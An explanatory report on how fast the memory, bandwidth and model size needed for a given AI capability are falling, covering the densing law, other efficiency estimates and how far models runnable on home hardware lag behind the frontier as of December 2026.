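# How Fast the Hardware Needed for a Given AI Capability Is Shrinking

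## What decides how much hardware a trained model needs?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Running one requires a processor, enough memory to hold the model, and a fast connection between the two. The amount of hardware needed for a given level of ability has been falling, as developers keep training new models that match older, much larger ones. Engineers can also compress a finished model by storing its numbers less precisely (quantization) or removing some of them (pruning), and they can train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation). The speed of this decline determines which computers can run which AI systems, and when.

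A model consists almost entirely of parameters, or weights, which are numbers that a developer's computers adjust until the model predicts text well. There are usually billions of them. Text goes in and comes out as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Adjusting the weights is called training, and running the finished model is called inference. Training takes far more computation, about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token of training text. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) uses that rule to estimate that training Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens took roughly 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. One Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that performs at most 312 trillion operations a second, would need about 640 years at that speed. Developers therefore train on thousands of chips at once, but they train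 each model only once, and anyone who has the weights can then run it on far less hardware.

Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI and other makers of closed models sell access through their own servers and often keep the size of the model secret, so outsiders can't work out what hardware it needs. Nearly all the evidence on shrinking hardware needs therefore comes from open-weight models.

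### Memory for the weights

Computers store each weight as a string of bits, and eight bits make a byte. The memory a model's weights take up is therefore:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly publish models with 16 bits per weight. At that precision, a model with 32 billion parameters needs 32 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 64 billion bytes of memory, or 64 gigabytes (GB). At 8 bits per weight it needs 32 GB, and at 4 bits 16 GB. Using fewer bits means rounding the weights, which makes the model somewhat less accurate.

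Real file sizes are close to what the formula predicts. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 32.8 billion parameters. At 16 bits the formula gives 65.6 GB, and the model's download page lists 65.5 GB. Compressed copies are a little larger than predicted. In ggml-org's *Qwen3-32B-GGUF*, a version for ordinary computers, the 8-bit file takes 34.8 GB and the 4-bit file 19.8 GB, where the formula gives 32.8 and 16.4. The compressed formats store scaling factors next to the rounded weights, and the 4-bit one also keeps some weights at higher precision. Nearly five bits per weight is therefore a better estimate than four for whether a "4-bit" model fits a particular machine.

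### Memory for the text

The weights are a fixed cost. A second demand on memory grows with the length of the text. For every token in the conversation so far, each layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the model uses again for every later token. Recomputing them each time would be wasteful, so the software keeps them in memory, in what engineers call the key-value cache. Its size is:

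cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number

The 2 stands for the key and the value. A key-value head is one of several parallel sets of keys and values within a layer. The head dimension is how many numbers each key or value contains.

Qwen3-32B has 64 layers and 8 key-value heads, according to Qwen. Its head dimension is 128, so the key-value cache holds 131,072 numbers per token, or 262,144 bytes at two bytes each. The cache takes up 8.6 GB for a text of 32,768 tokens, the longest the model handles without special settings. With those settings, the model handles up to 131,072 tokens, and the cache reaches 34 GB, far more than the 4-bit weights.

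Designers have found ways to shrink the cache. In Qwen3-32B, each layer has 64 query heads, the parts that look things up in the cache, and they share 8 sets of keys and values. If every query head had its own set, the cache would be eight times as large, about 69 GB for the same 32,768 tokens. Sharing reduces the memory needed per token, but the cache still grows in proportion to the text. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives the example of Llama 3 70B, which needs 42 GB of cache for a single text of 128,000 tokens, even with shared heads. More recent designs reduce the cache further. In Qwen3.8-27B, which Qwen released in August 2026, only 16 of the 64 layers keep a growing cache, and each token takes a quarter of the memory it does in Qwen3-32B. Two models with similar parameter counts may therefore differ severalfold in the memory they need for a long document.

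### Why memory speed sets the pace

The hardware must have enough memory to hold the model and must also run it at a bearable speed. A model writes one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. For each token, the processor has to read all the weights from memory and use each of them for one multiplication and one addition. The reading takes much longer than the arithmetic. For a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100, *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) puts the limit from arithmetic at around 10,000 tokens a second and the limit from memory at about 145. Memory is also the limit on ordinary processors. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) estimates that a desktop or server processor performs about a trillion operations a second and reads about 50 GB from memory in that time. At those rates, the processor would have to do 20 operations per byte to use its full capacity,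 but a 4-bit model requires only four.

The number of bytes a chip can read each second is its memory bandwidth, and it puts a ceiling on writing speed for one user:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The bytes read per token are the weights plus whatever has built up in the cache. (Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, read less.)

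A 32-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits has 16 GB of weights. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for gaming computers, has 32 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 1.79 terabytes a second, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition*. Dividing the bandwidth by the size of the weights gives a maximum of 112 tokens a second. Apple's *MacBook Pro Technical Specifications* lists a bandwidth of 170 GB a second for the laptop's M6 chip with 32 GB of memory, which lowers the maximum to about 11 tokens a second. The last column below repeats the calculation under more realistic conditions, with the actual 19.8 GB file and a full 32,768-token cache.

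| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Ceiling with 16 GB of weights | Ceiling with real file and full cache (28.4 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,790 GB/s | 112 tokens/s | 63 tokens/s |
| MacBook Pro, M5 Max (40-core GPU) | 64 GB | 614 GB/s | 38 tokens/s | 22 tokens/s |
| MacBook Pro, M5 Pro | 48 GB | 307 GB/s | 19 tokens/s | 11 tokens/s |
| MacBook Pro, M6 | 32 GB | 170 GB/s | 11 tokens/s | 6 tokens/s |

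The model barely fits on the M6 laptop, since 28.4 GB leaves less than 4 GB for the operating system and everything else. The version with 16 GB of memory could not hold the model.

Eleven tokens a second is faster than most people read, but slow for a model that reasons at length before answering. Qwen advises users to leave room for 32,768 tokens of output on most queries. Even at the higher ceilings in the table, an answer that long would take about five minutes on the graphics card and over fifty minutes on the M6 laptop.

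A model's maximum speed is the memory bandwidth divided by the bytes read per token, so shrinking a model also speeds it up. Cutting its weights from 16 bits to 4 quadruples the maximum, which Patel and Singh point out is about as much as Nvidia's data-centre chips gained in bandwidth over two generations. They calculate that a flagship phone with a bandwidth of 77 GB a second can run an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits at a speed of at most 19 tokens a second.

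These are ceilings, and how close real machines come to them varies widely. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four Nvidia data-centre chips, with one user and 16-bit weights. On the slowest chip, the L4 (300 GB a second), one of the models ran at 81% of its ceiling for a text of about 2,000 tokens. On the fastest, the H100 (3,350 GB a second), the same model reached 27%. Part of the shortfall came from a small delay before each step of the calculation, which matters much more when memory is fast. Chen reduced this delay by having the chip replay a recorded sequence of steps, which sped up the H100 by 26% and the L4 by 3%.

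Most of the laptops in the table have bandwidths around the L4's or below, so their ceilings are probably a fair guide to their actual speeds, though Apple's chips and software differ from Nvidia's. The RTX 5090's bandwidth falls between those of two other chips in Chen's test, one that reached 72% of its ceiling and one that reached 31%, so it may generate well under 112 tokens a second.

The speedup from compression also depends on the software. On the L4, Chen's 16-bit model took 62 milliseconds per token, and 4-bit weights should have cut that to roughly a quarter. The 4-bit versions took 59 milliseconds with the widely used bitsandbytes package, 45 with AutoAWQ and the Marlin code, and 17 with GPTQ and ExLlamaV2. The speed formula therefore holds only when the program takes advantage of the smaller weights, while the memory formula holds for any program.

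Raw processing power matters mainly while the model processes the user's prompt, before it starts generating text. All the prompt's tokens are available at once, so the processor can apply each weight it reads to many tokens. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a 32-billion-parameter model needs about 640 trillion operations to process a 10,000-token document. An A100 at its peak would finish in two seconds, while the desktop processor, at a trillion operations a second, would need almost eleven minutes. Data centres also share each reading of the weights across many tokens when generating text, by serving many users together. A person running a model alone at home can't do this, which is why bandwidth matters so much for home use.

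### What counts as the same capability

To measure how hardware needs fall for a given capability, researchers hold the capability fixed. They pick a score on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a marking scheme, and look for the smallest model that reaches it at each date. A single benchmark no longer separates good models once they all score near 100%, so many comparisons over longer periods use an index that combines several benchmarks.

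The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so models can be compared even if they took different tests (Epoch AI, *Overview*). The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5, at its medium setting, at 150, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four equal categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company also publishes separate indices for particular professions and fields. It revises its tests regularly, and even a minor update in August 2026 raised scores slightly (Artificial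 Analysis, 2026), so scores are comparable only within one version.

Models with nearly the same score can differ greatly in size. In an example from that month, reported by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Qwen3.8-27B, with 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on the Intelligence Index. That was one point behind both GLM-5.2, with 753 billion parameters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.7 trillion. By the memory formula, at 4 bits per weight, Qwen3.8-27B needs about 14 GB, GLM-5.2 about 377 GB and DeepSeek V4 Pro about 850 GB.

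Two models with the same total score can still differ on individual tests, so any claim that a capability "now fits on a laptop" depends on the test used to measure it. In Qwen's own comparison with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, Qwen3.8-27B did better on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software (61.7 against 53.4), but clearly worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions across many disciplines (30.8 against 40.0). The small model has overtaken the large one if capability is measured by the software test, but is still some way behind if it is measured by the exam.

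Hardware requirements matter for policy because proposals to limit AI by controlling chips assume that capable models need scarce chips. This is true of an 850 GB model, which needs a rack of data-centre hardware to run at a useful speed. Few companies make that hardware, and a government could hope to track it. A 14 GB model with almost the same score, however, runs on a gaming card. Chip controls might still determine who can train such a model, but once its weights are public, they would do little to limit who runs it.

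## How fast is the model size needed for a given ability falling?

Models of similar ability can differ widely in size at any one time, as Qwen3.8-27B and its much larger rivals show. To measure how fast the necessary size is falling, researchers have to compare models from different dates, which rarely reach exactly the same scores. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest, proposed a measure for this called capability density. The paper found that the highest density among open-weight models doubled about every 3.3 months. If so, the number of parameters needed for a given score halves in the same time.

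### How the densing law works

Capability density compares a model with a hypothetical reference model that gets the same score:

density = parameters the reference model would need for that score ÷ parameters the model has

If a model with 4 billion parameters scores as well as a reference model with 12 billion, Xiao and colleagues say its effective size is 12 billion parameters. Its density is 3, the ratio of its effective size to its actual size. They estimate the effective size in steps because nobody has trained a reference model at every size.

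They began by training small models of their own, with the same basic design and the same source of text, in six sizes from 5 million to 828 million parameters. Each size received between 10 and 60 tokens of training text per parameter. They then measured each model's loss on benchmark questions. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, so a lower loss is better. The answers included reasoning steps, which OpenAI's GPT-4o had written. To these results they fitted the formula

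loss = a ÷ N^α + b ÷ D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. More parameters and more text both reduce the loss, with diminishing returns.

The next step links loss to benchmark scores. Most of the reference models are too small to do better than guessing, so the group used better-trained open models, which have from half a billion to tens of billions of parameters. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the losses and scores of these models:

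score = c ÷ (1 + e^(−γ × (loss − l))) + d

The curve is flat at high losses, where models score no better than guessing. It climbs as the loss falls and flattens again near the top score. The group fitted it to models with under 4 billion parameters and found that it predicted the scores of two much larger models well.

Finally, they ran both formulas backwards. The S-curve turns a model's score into a loss, and the loss formula turns that into a number of parameters. Because the loss also depends on the amount of training text, they assumed that the reference model always gets 1 trillion tokens (D₀):

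effective size = ((loss − b ÷ D₀^β) ÷ a)^(−1/α)

Xiao and colleagues applied this method to 29 base models, meaning models that developers have not yet fine-tuned to follow instructions. They used five benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), BBH (logic problems), MATH (competition mathematics), and the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP. Meta's Llama 1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1. Google's Gemma-2-9B and ModelBest's own MiniCPM-3-4B, both from 2024, reached about 3. The group then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the highest density at each date:

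ln(highest density) = A × days since Llama 1 + B

The doubling time is ln 2 ÷ A. The preprint gives A as about 0.007, which makes the doubling time 99 days, or 3.3 months. Its more exact value of 0.0073 makes it 95 days. The journal version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, covers 51 models up to April 2025 and reports a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's announcement, *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* (2025).

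Doubling every m months means growing by a factor of 2^(12 ÷ m) a year, which is about 12 for the preprint and 11 for the journal version. At the slower rate, a 32-billion-parameter model that takes up 16 GB at 4 bits per weight would be matched a year later by a 3-billion-parameter model that takes up 1.5 GB.

### How reliable is the estimate?

The trend line follows only the densest model at each date. This is sensible for finding the smallest machine that could reach a given score, but it is a poor guide to typical models or the strongest ones. Llama 3.1 405B was among the best open-weight models of 2024, but the densest models had only a few billion parameters. Xiao and colleagues conclude that a model half the size can match the current state of the art after about three months, which goes further than their data. In their example, a 2.4-billion-parameter MiniCPM model matched Mistral-7B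 with 35% of the parameters, four months later. Neither model was near the frontier.

Choosing the right model can matter as much as waiting for a new one. GLM-5.2 has 28 times as many parameters as Qwen3.8-27B but scores almost the same on the Intelligence Index. If the model size needed for a given ability halves every 3.3 months, a 28-fold reduction takes 16 months.

The reference models are another weak point. The largest had 828 million parameters and was trained on at most about 50 billion tokens. A density of 3 for Gemma-2-9B implies a reference model with some 27 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, which is 33 times the size and 20 times the text of anything the group trained. An error in this extrapolation that grows with the score would change the slope of the line, since newer models score higher. An error that doubled every effective size would only move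 the whole line up. The formulas make the first kind of error a real risk, because near the top of the S-curve a gain of a point or two corresponds to a large drop in loss. And as the loss approaches b ÷ D₀^β, the lowest that a trillion tokens allow, the effective size rises towards infinity. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the growth rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models.

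The benchmarks date from 2020 to 2022, so newer models are more likely to have been trained on the questions or close copies of them, which would raise their scores without making them more capable. The group left out fine-tuned models partly for this reason, but they note that many developers now mix similar material into ordinary training. They also relied mainly on scores from the developers' own reports and concede that some models are over-optimised for benchmarks. These problems probably make the measured decline in size faster than the real one, though nobody has worked out by how much.

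Benjamin and Lawrence (2026), in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, call the densing law "very suspect". They object to the tiny in-house reference models and to confounding factors that the analysis does not control for, and they allege "several statistical tricks" without saying which. Their most useful objection is that developers may simply be using more and more computation to train small models. Xiao and colleagues partly agree, attributing much of the rise in density to more and better training text. Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. The cause doesn't matter to someone who wants to run a model at home, because a smaller model needs less memory however it was trained. But it affects how long the trend can last, since developers can't increase the training of small models tenfold every couple of years indefinitely.

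The rate has also changed before. On MMLU alone, the group found that density grew about 6-fold per year until the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and about 14-fold per year afterwards. Their published data end in April 2025, so applying the 3.5-month figure to late-2026 models assumes the pace has held since. The figure also doesn't apply to every ability. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) found no improvement over time in how many obscure facts models of a given size can recall.

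### Compressed models usually had lower density

Xiao and colleagues also compared five compressed models with the larger models they were made from. Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B are pruned and distilled versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-2B are distilled from Gemma-2-27B. Only Gemma-2-9B had a higher density than the larger model it was made from.

A lower density means that compression reduced a model's effective size by a larger proportion than its parameter count. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model has an effective size of 12 billion, and a developer compresses it to 4 billion parameters with an effective size of 4 billion. The new model needs half the memory but has only a third of the effective size. It is still useful on a machine that can't hold the original, and it may beat older models with 4 billion parameters. The result surprised the group,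 who had expected pruning to raise density by removing the least useful parts of a model. They suspect that the developers had not trained the compressed models for long enough.

Five models from two families are a small sample, and the one exception was among the densest models in the study. Still, the comparison suggests that most of the measured gain came from training new models better, and that compressing existing ones was not a dependable shortcut. Density counts parameters regardless of how many bits each one takes, so it doesn't include savings from quantization. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a model by a further factor of four, a one-time saving equal to less than seven months of progress at the densing law's rate.

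### Other measures of efficiency

Several other groups have estimated yearly gains in efficiency, but nearly all of them measured training computation or price. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how much less computation developers need to train a model of a given capability. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and assumed that

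capability = k × ln(training operations) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with extra computation, and b is the quality of the developer's methods and data. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Llama models, since the models within each generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year. The estimate is very sensitive to k. Using Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4, using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. For the models with the best methods at each date, rather than the most capable ones, the central estimate was 9. The analysis excluded distilled models, because the computation that went into the teacher model would distort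 the comparison.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined how the best scores changed at a fixed amount of training computation. Using results from about 7,000 models, they estimated an upper limit for each amount of computation, defined as the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. On four of six benchmarks, the limit fitted to one period still held in the next, with the share of newer models above it staying within two percentage points of the expected 2%. The main exception was competition mathematics, where the limit kept rising. The older limits also held for most of 2,400 additional models, from as late as March 2026, again with mathematics as the main exception.

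The same paper contains a smaller analysis of parameters, the only other direct evidence on model size among these studies. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the top score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest MATH problems between the earliest and latest models in their data, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. These estimates confirm that small models improved a great deal, and much more in mathematics than on a test that relies heavily on knowledge, but they don't give a yearly rate at which the model size needed for a given score fell.

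Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, tracked the cost of running a whole benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price per token any provider charged, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among models that offered the best value when they came out, the cost of reaching a given score fell about 5-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 12-fold on a mathematics test modelled on the AIME competition. Their data on software repair were too sparse to establish a trend.

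Part of this fall came from cheaper chips and competition between providers. To isolate technical progress, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any company can offer, so there is little room for high profit margins. Prices for these models fell 4.6-fold a year on the science questions and 4.7-fold on mathematics. Hardware improved by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and dividing by that leaves roughly 3-fold a year for what they call algorithmic progress.

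Even this figure holds only for the best-value open-weight models. Across all open-weight models, the hardware-adjusted price of a given science score did not fall. The pace also varied with the level of ability. For all providers combined, and before adjusting for hardware, the price fell 1.7-fold a year in the lowest band of science scores and 31-fold a year in the highest.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, needed a single rate for an economic model of AI research and combined four existing estimates. Half the weight went to the 3.2-fold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues found on science questions. The rest was split equally between three estimates of training efficiency:

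- the computation for training language models to a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months
- the equivalent for image recognition halved every 9 months
- improvements that help equally at every scale of training added only about 9% a year.

The combined rate is about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. This rate summarizes earlier work, so it adds no independent evidence.

### Why the rates differ

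| Source | What stays fixed | What changes | Yearly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, preprint | Score on five benchmarks | Parameters of the densest open-weight model | Falls 12-fold |
| Journal version, as reported by Tsinghua University | Benchmark score | Parameters of the densest open-weight model | Falls 11-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined capability score | Training computation | Falls 6-fold (range 1 to 50) |
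| Gundlach and colleagues, best-value models | Science or mathematics score | Price of running the test | Falls 5-fold (science) or 12-fold (mathematics) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, best-value open-weight models | Science or mathematics score | Price, adjusted for cheaper hardware | Falls 3-fold (range for science 1.5 to 6.8) |
| Tadepalli | Performance on various tasks | Computation for running and for training models, weighted equally | Falls 2.5-fold (range 1.5 to 7.5) |
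| Zhang and colleagues | Training computation | Top score | Little change on four of six tests, clear rise in mathematics |

Model size can fall faster than training computation because developers can make up for a smaller model by training it on more data. At six operations per parameter per token, 10²⁴ operations are enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 2.4 trillion tokens or an 8-billion-parameter model on 21 trillion. The smaller model needs about a ninth of the memory. Developers can also use more total computation to train a small model. The MMLU-Pro results of Zhang and colleagues fit this explanation well. For a fixed amount of training computation, the top score hardly moved from one period to the next, while for a fixed size of 13 billion parameters it more than tripled over the whole span. The most likely reason is that newer small models received far more training,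 as Benjamin and Lawrence suggested.

Tadepalli cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times more computation in training can cut the computation needed to run a model by about a factor of ten. Estimates of training efficiency do not include this tradeoff, which is one of the main ways the hardware needed at home shrinks.

Price and model size can also diverge because of token counts and architecture. A model with a quarter of the parameters that writes four times as many tokens to reach an answer costs about as much to run as the larger one, but it fits in a quarter of the memory, so the price doesn't reflect the decline in size. Mixture-of-experts models have the opposite effect, because they are cheap per token but the machine still has to store all their weights. Gundlach and colleagues found that these models made up much of the best-value group at medium and high prices. A 3-fold fall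 in price therefore doesn't imply a 3-fold fall in the memory needed.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay on these estimates, likewise argues that similar yearly rates describe different things. It accepts the 3-fold figure for the cost of running models and attributes most of it to distillation. This is compatible with the low densities of the distilled models above, since a distilled model can be less dense than its original and still outperform an older model of the same size.

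The densing law is the most relevant estimate for memory, but its rate of 11- or 12-fold a year is probably near the upper end of what is plausible. That rate describes the best small models on older tests, and contamination of those tests would make it too high. After one year, a model equal to today's 32-billion-parameter model would need 1.5 GB for its weights at the densing law's rate, or 5.3 GB if size fell only 3-fold a year. After two years, the two forecasts would differ by a factor of 13.

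## How soon does a model matching the frontier run on a home computer?

The lag for a given machine is the time between the world's best models reaching a score and a model that fits on that machine reaching it too. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated a lag of 6 to 12 months for the best open-weight models that fit on a single top-end gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500.

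### What Epoch AI compared

Epoch AI's four measures were GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, the Intelligence Index and LMArena. LMArena is a website where people ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer. LMArena uses the votes to rate each model on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning.

The card's 32 GB of memory limits model size, and none of the open-weight models in the comparison has more than 33 billion parameters. A model of that size fits on the card with room for the key-value cache at 4 bits per weight, but doesn't fit at 16 bits. Benchmark scores usually come from uncompressed models, so a 4-bit copy run at home may perform slightly worse than the scores in the comparison.

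For each measure in Epoch AI's data, the table below compares the best small model as of August 2025 with the first frontier model in the data that scored at least as high.

| Measure | Best small model | First frontier model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | EXAONE 4.0 32B, July 2025 (74%) | OpenAI's o1, December 2024 (75%) | 7 months |
| MMLU-Pro | EXAONE 4.0 32B, July 2025 (82%) | o1, December 2024 (84%) | 7 months |
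| Intelligence Index | Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, July 2025 (53) | OpenAI's o3-mini, January 2025 (55) | 6 months |
| LMArena | Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, July 2025 (1,382) | o1, December 2024 (1,398) | 8 months |

Some earlier lags were longer. The version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023 has a rating of 1,314 on LMArena. The first small model in the data to match it was Alibaba's QwQ-32B, 16 months later in March 2025.

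Epoch AI warns that developers tend to tune small open models to particular tests more than they do other models, so the lag behind the frontier could be somewhat longer in real use. A possible example in its data is Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from August 2025. It scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, just above the 60% of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, but 52% on MMLU-Pro, where Claude scored 77%. Judged by GPQA Diamond's science questions alone, a model small enough to fit on a phone matched a frontier model in under ten months. Tuning may explain why the small model trailed Claude on MMLU-Pro but not on GPQA Diamond, but so may MMLU-Pro's greater reliance on stored knowledge.

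### GPT-4 and Gemma 2 27B

The June 2023 version of GPT-4, the best-known model in the data, has an LMArena rating of 1,275. A year later, in June 2024, Google released Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model with a rating of 1,286. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, but Epoch AI's data include an estimate of 1.8 trillion parameters. If that is right, Gemma matched GPT-4 with about 1/67 as many parameters.

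The saving in memory is larger still if the small model is also compressed:

- GPT-4 at 16 bits: 1.8 trillion × 16 ÷ 8 = 3,600 GB
- Gemma 2 27B at 4 bits: 27 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 13.5 GB

That is a 267-fold reduction, from a rack of data-centre hardware to a gaming card. Only a factor of 67 comes from the newer model. The other factor of four comes from quantization, which OpenAI could also have applied to GPT-4. A 67-fold reduction in a year is far more than the 11- or 12-fold reduction the densing law predicts, probably because GPT-4 was much larger than it needed to be for this score, even by the standards of 2023.

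An 11-point lead on the Elo scale means that voters would prefer Gemma's answer about 52% of the time, so the two models were practically level. But LMArena measures which answers people like, and voters tend to reward clear, well-presented replies to everyday questions. Their votes are a poor measure of how well a model recalls obscure facts, works through a long document or completes a task with many steps. The other measures don't show whether Gemma matched GPT-4 at these things either. On GPQA Diamond, Gemma scored 36% and GPT-4 31%, but guessing gets 25% on these four-option questions, so neither model could do much of the test. The comparison shows that within a year a home computer could run a model that holds a conversation about as well as GPT-4, but not that Gemma could replace GPT-4 in general.

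### What runs at home in December 2026

Alibaba released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December 2026. It designed the model for local use, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). The name indicates a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are used for each token. Qwen's download page lists 57 billion because it also counts a lookup table with 20.5 billion parameters and a 2-billion-parameter module that speeds up text generation by drafting several tokens ahead.

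Kellogg (2026), in *Qwen4's 35B is really about 55B*, explains how the table works. At each token, the model converts the last two tokens and the last three, such as "York City" and "New York City", into eight row numbers each and reads those rows from the table. Each of the 16 rows holds 128 learned numbers, so the model gets 2,048 numbers about the phrase it has just read. The main part of the model then determines how much of this information to use.

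At 16 bits, the table takes about 41 GB, but the model reads only 4 kilobytes of it per token. Even at 100 tokens a second, that is less than half a megabyte a second, which an ordinary solid-state drive (SSD) can easily supply. The table can therefore stay on the drive while the rest of the model is in fast memory. Parameter count is now a less reliable guide to the hardware a model needs than it used to be, because over a third of this model's parameters need no fast memory.

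With the table on the drive, the weights of the 4-bit versions need 20.5 to 24.7 GB of memory, according to *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that makes compressed models. The 3-bit versions need 17.2 to 19.4 GB, and the 8-bit version needs 40.5 GB. An RTX 5090 can hold any of the 4-bit versions with at least 7 GB left for the cache and working memory. 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), a Chinese press report on the release, notes that a Mac mini with 24 GB can run a 3-bit version.

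The model is also fast for its size. Only 3 billion parameters are active for each token, so at 4 bits per parameter the computer reads about 1.5 GB per token. By the speed formula, the MacBook Pro with an M6 chip could generate up to 113 tokens a second, compared with 11 for a 32-billion-parameter model that uses all its weights. 智东西 also reports that a developer got 123 tokens a second on an RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020.

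Meta released another model of this kind, Muse Glimmer 30B, in August 2026. *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer* (Dent, 2026) describes it as a slimmed-down model. Its 30 billion parameters take up 15 GB at 4 bits by the memory formula, so it needs less fast memory than Qwen4-35B-A3B.

### How far behind is Qwen4-35B-A3B?

Qwen4-35B-A3B scored 25 on the Intelligence Index at its highest effort setting, according to 智东西. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November, scored 65. The two scores are comparable because both models came out after Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the index on 27 October.

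Version 5 is much harder than earlier versions. Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 52 in August, now scores 20, five points behind the newer Qwen4's 25. Comparing Qwen4's score with the August score would wrongly suggest that small models had become much worse.

Converting the 40-point gap into a lag requires knowing when a frontier model first scored 25. The Intelligence Index can't provide this date because, as Globaia notes, version 5 re-scored only the newest models. Artificial Analysis has a separate Progress Index, which places models released years apart on one scale and gives at least a lower limit on the lag. In early December, the strongest open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the frontier on the Progress Index. Kimi scored 46 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, so Qwen4-35B-A3B, at 25, is almost certainly further behind.

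An earlier model of the same size allows a more direct estimate. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, from February 2026, scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 in April 2025, so the small model was at least ten months behind. This figure is rough and could be off by several months in either direction, because Epoch AI's uncertainty range for the small model's score is 141 to 151.

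Qwen3.8-27B came out six months after Claude Opus 4.6 and beat it at repairing software, but not on Humanity's Last Exam. It was therefore probably less than six months behind the frontier in software repair and more than six months behind on the exam.

Ten months is a reasonable working estimate of how far home computers lag behind the frontier in general ability in December 2026, though it rests mainly on one older model. It would put Qwen4-35B-A3B roughly level with the frontier of February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out. It is also within the range Epoch AI found in 2025, so there is no clear sign that the lag has been shrinking or growing.

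### Larger open-weight models are closer to the frontier

Lags of three or four months, by contrast, are for open-weight models of any size. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long before each major open-weight release a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on the Progress Index. Several flagship releases since 2024 were two to six months behind at launch, including Llama 3.1 405B (71 days) and DeepSeek-R1 (130 days).

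The lag also grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December. By then, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best open-weight model from a US company, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that the companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true lags longer.

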